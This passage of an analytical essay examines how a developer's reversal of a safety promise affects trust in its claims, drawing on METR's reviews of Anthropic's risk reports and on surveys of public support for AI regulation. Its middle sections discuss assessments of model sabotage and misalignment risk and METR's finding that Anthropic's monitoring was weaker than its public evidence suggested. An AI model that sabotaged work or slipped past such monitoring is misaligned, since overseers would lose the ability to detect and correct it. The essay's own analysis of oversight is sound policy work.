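Some people reasonably count an open reversal in a developer's favour, because a company willing to announce an embarrassing change may also be willing to announce bad news about its models. To add this to the example, suppose that nine in ten reliable developers that reverse a promise announce it openly, compared with five in ten unreliable ones. An open announcement then raises the chance that the developer is reliable from 0.44 to 0.58, and belief in its safety claim from 0.72 to 0.75. If outsiders discover a reversal that the developer kept quiet,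 the chance of reliability falls to 0.13 and belief in the claim to 0.65.

On these numbers, openness restores nearly half of the lost belief. In practice it may justify less than that, because some changes are impossible to hide. Anyone could compare the old and new versions of Anthropic's safety policy, so even an insincere company would have had good reason to announce the change and explain it before others did.

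A disclosure is stronger evidence of candour when outsiders could not have found the problem themselves. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for misuse involving chemical and biological weapons. A company that cared only about appearances could have fixed the gap and kept quiet. Its disclosure of the fourth hacking incident is weaker evidence, because Anthropic found the incident in transcripts it was preparing to share with METR, which might have noticed it anyway.

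### Judging the evidence instead of the speaker

A mathematician's bad character doesn't invalidate a proof that other people can check. If outsiders could check safety claims the same way, a developer's broken promises would hardly matter. Cotra wants the field to move in this direction. She argues that developers and outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can make the difficult judgments themselves and have to trust only that evaluators aren't lying. Published evidence would also help outsiders distinguish competent evaluators from overly friendly ones.

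At present, however, the developer runs most of the tests, chooses which results to report and withholds what it considers sensitive. Someone who doubts the developer also has reason to doubt its selection of evidence. An outside evaluator only partly solves this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the heavily redacted November report, states that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to accept METR's judgment on evidence about which informed people might disagree.

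An outside check can still be worth a great deal to someone who never sees the evidence. Suppose an evaluator passes every safe model but also wrongly passes one unsafe model in ten. An observer who ignores the developer's claim and relies only on the evaluator's verdict reaches a belief in low risk of

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.94

This calculation doesn't use the developer's reliability, so the reversal doesn't change the result. The evaluator's verdict is also stronger evidence than a claim from a developer the observer knows to be reliable, which would give 0.88.

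This assumes that an unreliable developer cannot influence the result. Gyges is so sceptical of METR's independence that he thinks presenting it as a meaningful check on Anthropic looks like an attempt to evade oversight. Even if that suspicion is unfounded, the check could weaken because an evaluator depends on the developer for access and information. If unreliable developers could get half of their unsafe models past the evaluator, belief after a reversal would be 0.82 instead of 0.94, and the developer's reliability would matter again. A poor test can lower belief even more than a dishonest developer can. If the evaluator wrongly passed six in ten unsafe models, regardless of who built them, belief would be only 0.71, about the same as after an unchecked claim from the developer that broke its promise.

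### What METR made of Anthropic's claim

METR's review of Anthropic's August report is a test of how far an outside check can settle such a claim. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review, dated 20 October, as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the employee-like access that METR later received. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

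Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or its training of models to behave as intended. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

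The claim was therefore probably true, but Anthropic had not established it with much confidence. The finding about monitoring also affects credibility, because the public version probably left readers with too favourable an impression. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for leaving those examples out, but even careful readers could not have corrected for what was missing. This limits how far readers can follow the advice to judge a claim by its evidence.

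METR had raised similar doubts before. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, METR (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because the models' capabilities were limited. In March 2026, METR (2026) criticised the strength of some of Anthropic's reasoning about sabotage by Opus 4.6 and doubted that the company's alignment tests were sensitive enough. Two months later, METR (2026) did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion about models automating AI research.

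The most recent review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, concerns the same danger. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic intended as an early warning. Someone who looked only at the overall verdict would miss this disagreement about how close the danger was.

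A model's limited capabilities can reassure people only while they last. Anthropic says one limitation of its own case is that its models' relevant capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale. While a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, risk is low whoever built it, so the main example can reasonably start from the same probability for reliable and unreliable developers. Once a model is strong enough, risk stays low only if the developer has trained and guarded it well, which a careless or dishonest developer is less likely to have done. The version of the example in which belief falls from 0.76 to 0.64 is then more realistic than the main one. A promise that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 may therefore matter less for judging the models METR reviewed that autumn than for judging their more capable successors.

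## Public support for voluntary commitments after a broken one

A voluntary commitment is a developer's promise to limit its own conduct in ways no law requires, such as by training and guarding its models carefully. When a developer breaks such a promise, the evidence suggests that public support shifts toward laws requiring such care, but less than one might expect. Many people who distrust AI companies also distrust the government, and most people already wanted AI regulated.

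### Approving, believing and preferring

People can approve of a promise without believing the company will keep it, and they can believe it but still prefer a law. If a developer promises to let outsiders test whether its models could help make biological weapons, nearly everyone may approve, including sceptics who expect the company to drop the tests as soon as they delay a release. Those sceptics may therefore want a law, or they may settle for the promise because they think Congress would write a bad law.

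A reversal mainly damages people's belief that companies will keep their promises. People who are angry that a company dropped a promise usually still approve of what it promised. Whether they now prefer a law depends partly on what they think of the government. Suppose, for illustration, that a law and a promise would prevent the same harm at the same cost, so that people prefer whichever they think is more likely to work. Suppose also that the reversal lowers their estimate of the chance that companies will keep the promise from 50% to 30%. Only people who give the law between a 30% and 50% chance of working would change sides, because those who give it a higher chance already preferred the law and those who give it a lower chance still prefer the promise.

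### When a promise takes the place of a law

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether companies can prevent strict laws by making modest promises. They ran experiments on American voters, environmental activists and government officials. One question, printed in their *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), was whether the government should ban the sale of bluefin tuna. Respondents also considered whether it should do so if all tuna fishing companies had voluntarily agreed to stay out of 20% of the waters where the fish live, or 40% in another version. In a different scenario, only half the companies had agreed. The experiments covered five other issues, including plastic packaging, insecticides and the fuel efficiency of cars.

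Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to want the stricter law, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. In a 2017 working paper of the same title, the researchers had reported an effect only when nearly all companies took part.

Some of the promises were small. The proposed law on cars would have required at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020, while the weaker promise was for 40. The researchers considered 40 similar to the existing federal standard, although the promise set a minimum for every new car and the standard set only an average.

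Respondents in these experiments had to suppose that the companies would "take these steps", so their answers show what people prefer when they assume that companies keep their word. A reversal undermines that assumption and leaves one fewer company taking part. Both changes should make a law more attractive, but the experiments didn't test this, because no respondent saw a company join a programme and later leave it.

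Because full participation matters, some AI promises may never have done much to reduce demand for a law. Anthropic argued that its promise to pause could not work unless rivals matched it, which they had not. A promise by one company covers even less of an industry than the programmes that half the companies joined. If such a promise never persuaded many people that a law was unnecessary, breaking it would not add much support for one.

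### When a promise prepares the way for a law

A company's promise can also increase support for regulation. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, asked what happens to support for a law when companies adopt the practice it would require, such as selling eggs from cage-free hens. People might conclude that companies have dealt with the problem, or they might start to see it as something that needs regulating. In two studies, companies' announcements could increase support for legislation, though the effect differed with people's politics. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could cite companies' endorsements when explaining a proposed law to the public.

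The two sets of results may differ because the researchers asked about different kinds of law. The laws in Dana and Nadler's study would have made companies do what some were already doing. Those in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues went much further than the companies' promises, for example by banning plastic containers when companies had only offered to use more recycled plastic. Perhaps a promise makes a law with the same content look practical and a stricter law look unnecessary. No experiment described here directly compared the two kinds of law.

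If this explanation is right, AI developers' promises to test their models could help pass a law requiring tests but weaken support for a law banning the most dangerous models. Reversing those promises might revive interest in a ban, but it might also suggest that the promises were impractical and should not become law. Anthropic's statement that it could not follow some safety measures alone could instead lead people to conclude that the measures are practical only if everyone has to follow them.

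### When people stop believing the promise

The closest experiment to a broken promise is *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022), which surveyed 2,112 Swiss adults in late 2019. Respondents answered questions about either retailers, which had promised to reduce plastic packaging, or car importers, which had promised to sell more electric cars. A comparison group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second group read about the companies' voluntary efforts, and a third read the same account followed by what looked like a magazine article accusing the companies of greenwashing, or exaggerating how green they are. The article about retailers argued that paper packaging is no better than plastic and called such environmental claims "a bold lie that we, as consumers, like to believe".

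The table shows how the answers of people who read the accusation differed from those of the comparison group, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Retailers | Car importers |
|---|---|---|
| The voluntary measures work | −0.83 | −0.54 |
| A law should require public reports from companies | −0.19 | +0.24 |
| A law should drastically cut use of the product | −0.04 | +0.18 |
| Consumers are responsible for the problem | +0.42 | +0.06 |
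| Regulation would be costly for consumers | +0.14 | −0.31 |

The accusation clearly reduced belief in the voluntary measures in both industries. But it did not significantly raise support for either kind of law when the results for both industries were combined.

Demand for regulation rose only under certain conditions. Among people who read the accusation against car importers, support for compulsory reports was 0.24 points higher than in the comparison group, a difference that could still be due to chance. It was 0.27 points higher than among people who had read only about the companies' efforts, which is somewhat stronger evidence. Kolcava suggests that this may be partly because electric cars were already a good alternative. People who read this accusation also expected regulation to cost consumers less. Those who read the accusation against retailers put more responsibility on consumers,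 which may have weakened their demand for a law.

Support for regulation also rose among people on the political right and people less concerned about the environment, and some of these increases were unlikely to be due to chance. These groups had initially wanted less regulation, so their support had more room to rise. On the left, reading about the companies' efforts lowered support for regulation, and the accusation did little more than cancel that effect. These comparisons are less reliable than the main results because Kolcava could not assign people's politics at random.

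A greenwashing accusation also differs from a reversal. The Swiss companies had not withdrawn their promises, and readers could dismiss the article as one journalist's opinion. A developer that deletes a promise from its own policy provides firmer evidence, which might change people's views more. But the respondents had to read the article, while most of the public may never hear about a developer's policy change.

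### How strongly people prefer public rules for AI

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, offer the broadest evidence on how people want AI to be governed. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person made nine choices, each between two proposed sets of AI rules. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

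Respondents cared much more about the aim of the rules than about who developed them. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose proposals aimed at safety than those aimed at innovation. They were roughly 3 points more likely to choose proposals from governments than those from technology firms, at about 51.5% versus 48.5%.

The small preference for governments over firms did not hold in every country. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States favoured governments, Brazilians slightly favoured firms, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Across all seven countries, respondents preferred governments for AI in policing and warfare but had no clear preference for AI at work.

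The preference also grew after the first subject. Respondents answered questions about work, policing and warfare in random order. Compared with the first subject, the gap in favour of governments was 4 points wider for the second and 3 points wider for the third. Since the average gap was only about 3 points, respondents probably had almost no preference at the start. An opinion that changes this much within one survey might also change after a well-publicised reversal, though perhaps not for long.

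People who knew more about AI preferred governments more strongly. Respondents counted as knowledgeable if they answered three factual questions correctly, one of which involved recognising Anthropic as an AI company. Respondents with a university education, a high income and a professional job also leaned further towards governments than people with none of these. The people most likely to notice a reversal may therefore already be the most convinced that companies should not write the rules.

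The experiment is only indirect evidence about voluntary commitments. Respondents judged rules that technology firms would develop, and such rules could sound more binding than a promise that one company can withdraw. None of the proposals mentioned whether a company had kept its past commitments.

### Trust in companies and support for restrictions

An American survey links trust in AI companies more directly to support for restrictions. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 1,099 adults who took the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey between May and July 2023. They measured trust in AI companies partly by asking whether developers put safety over profits and could control their systems. Respondents also rated their support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced systems,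 such as AI smarter than humans.

People who trusted the companies more were less supportive of slowing AI and of bans. With demographics, exposure to AI, and trust in government and in AI itself held constant, each additional standard deviation of trust in companies went with 0.27 standard deviations less support for slowing AI and 0.11 less for bans. When how dangerous people thought AI was was also held constant, the first figure shrank to 0.14 and the link with bans disappeared. Fear of AI may explain some of the original pattern, since it could make people both distrust companies and want bans.

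Suppose nevertheless that trust in companies does affect what people want, and that a reversal lowers it by half a standard deviation, or about 0.9 points on a 7-point scale. Support for slowing AI would then rise by

0.5 × 0.27 × 1.56 ≈ 0.21 points

on another 7-point scale, where 1.56 is the standard deviation of that support. With the smaller coefficient, the rise would be 0.11 points. Either would be hard to detect in an ordinary poll, even though the loss of trust was large.

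Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and the view that AI needs regulation. This doesn't necessarily contradict Bullock and colleagues, because a person who trusts a company can want rules for it but oppose slowing it down. In the seven-country survey, even people with high trust in technology companies slightly preferred rules developed by governments.

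Trust in companies also tends to go with trust in government. In the AIMS data, trust in AI companies correlated at 0.68 with answers to a simple question about trusting governments. If a reversal makes people more cynical about powerful institutions in general, they may lose faith in the government as well as the company, and have no new reason to prefer a law to a voluntary commitment.

### How far companies kept their promises to the White House

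The public's doubts about voluntary commitments would matter less if companies had a good record of keeping them. The best test so far concerns eight promises that leading technology companies made to the White House, beginning in July 2023. They included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. Fifteen companies signed in 2023 and Apple joined a year later, so the effort was much broader than one developer's safety policy.

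Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the promises into 30 requirements and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024 that each company had met them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had the least time to act, scored 13%.

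Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run it. Anthropic was the only company to describe a programme for detecting threats from its own staff.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. The researchers gave a point only when a company had published enough evidence, and only one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything. A company that protected its models well but didn't disclose how could therefore score low. Some high scores also overstate what companies did. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that made no such models still received credit. Many promises were vague enough that two researchers, scoring independently, initially agreed on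 only 76% of decisions.

The study therefore shows how little outsiders could confirm, which is a problem in itself. In the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, people wanted less regulation when they assumed that every company was keeping its promises. The list of companies that signed the White House commitments could encourage the same assumption long before anyone knew which of them had complied. By the time Wang and colleagues showed how incomplete the evidence was, any effect on public demand for a law might already have occurred.

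### Little confidence in either side

A reversal should lead people to support a law only if they think the government can do better. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from February 2026 in which 67% of 5,119 US adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. The figures in the table come from Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, and each party includes people who lean towards it.

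| Share with little or no confidence | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Government to regulate AI effectively** | 62% | 67% |
| Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| **Companies to develop and use AI responsibly** | 59% | 59% |
| Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| Democrats | 59% | 65% |

The survey ended on 23 February, the day before Anthropic's new policy took effect, so it cannot show how people reacted to that change. But between the 2024 survey and this one, Google dropped its ban on weapons work and OpenAI completed its restructuring, yet the overall share of people who lacked confidence in companies stayed the same. Democrats lost confidence in both companies and the government after a Republican became president, while Republicans gained confidence in both. Party loyalty explains this pattern more easily than broken promises do.

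At least 26% of Americans must have lacked confidence in both sides, because the shares who lacked confidence in each, 67% and 59%, add up to 126%. The overlap could be as high as 59%. For these people, a company's reversal confirms what they already thought, and a law may not seem like much of an improvement.

Yet people can doubt the government and still support regulation. In a University of Pennsylvania survey, nearly two-thirds of Americans, including majorities in both parties, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (Weingarten, 2026, *Most Americans say government regulates AI ‘too little,’ survey shows*). Some people may lack confidence in the government because it has not acted. Others may expect a law to work badly but still prefer it to a promise that a company can withdraw. In Pew's survey, 63% said that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly.

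The earlier example with two probabilities is therefore too simple to describe many people, who do not see promises and laws as alternatives. They may want a law to set a minimum and promises to go beyond it. A reversal then removes one protection without changing their opinion of the other.

A visible reversal probably makes people who notice it doubt voluntary commitments, so the argument that it shifts public support from such commitments to law is partly right. But demand for AI regulation is already high, as it was for Swiss laws on disposable products, so there is less room for it to rise. The people most likely to change their minds are those who trusted companies and saw little need for a law. In Pew's survey, Republicans had more confidence in companies than Democrats did, so a reversal might change more Republicans' minds, unless they saw the dispute in party terms.

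A reversal could still affect legislation even if public opinion doesn't change. Kolcava concluded that short-term shifts in opinion are unlikely to restrain companies, and that organised petitions and campaigns matter more. Campaigners and officials are also more likely than the general public to know exactly what a company promised.

### Do promises lead to laws or delay them?

Supporters can argue that voluntary commitments set standards before legislators are ready to act. Wang and colleagues note that companies can try out different ways of meeting a voluntary commitment and follow the same practice in several countries. A commitment can also outlast the government that asked for it. President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but nobody cancelled the commitments companies had made to his White House.

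A broken promise can still serve as a standard. Because Anthropic had written down when it would pause, critics could show what it had given up. Legislators could use similar conditions in a law, and cite the reversal as evidence that a company under competitive pressure won't follow them on its own.

The opposing view is that promises help companies delay regulation. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an economic model of activism and regulation, finds that self-regulation can save administrative costs but also leads to delays. Wang and colleagues warn that a commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. Malhotra and colleagues found that modest promises discouraged officials as well as voters from supporting regulation, so regulation could be delayed even if public opinion did not change.

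Delaying a law is especially harmful if the chance to pass one does not last. If Anthropic's promise to pause helped to postpone a law, as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism implies, the public ended up with neither the promise nor the law. But no study cited here shows that the promise had this effect, and Congress might not have acted anyway.

Both views can be right about different promises. A promise is more likely to lead to a law if it is precise enough to copy, outsiders can check it, and the company supports making it compulsory. A vague promise by a whole industry is the most likely to delay a law, because it can reassure people without giving them anything to check. Many of the White House commitments were vague in this way, although the companies said they would follow them only until regulations on the same issues came into force.

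### When developers ask for a law

In November 2026 Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law for the leading AI developers. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules or the regulator and uses them for its own benefit, for example by imposing costs that large companies can afford but new competitors can't.

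It is reasonable to suspect that a developer asking for regulation is acting out of self-interest. Dana and Nadler mention research on companies that adopt costly standards in the hope of triggering tougher regulation, which would raise their rivals' costs. But a developer that sincerely believed it could not make AI safe alone would also ask for a law that binds its rivals, so the request is weak evidence of its motives.

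The details of Amodei's proposal are better evidence on the charge of capture. Compulsory testing could favour large companies if it applied to every developer, but his plan concerns the leading ones. A government power to block training would first affect the companies building the strongest models, including Anthropic. The charge would be more convincing if a company lobbied to choose its own evaluators or to have its existing practices automatically count as compliance.

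Researchers have not tested whether asking for a law restores trust in a developer that broke a promise. In Robison's experiments on politicians, an allegation of selfish motives wiped out the benefit of a good explanation, and an accusation of regulatory capture is that kind of allegation. A developer could answer it by following the rules it proposes until Congress acts, and by publishing evidence that it has done so. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies could publish such a report six months after making a commitment. These steps would burden the developer immediately, while a call for legislation would do so only if the law passed.
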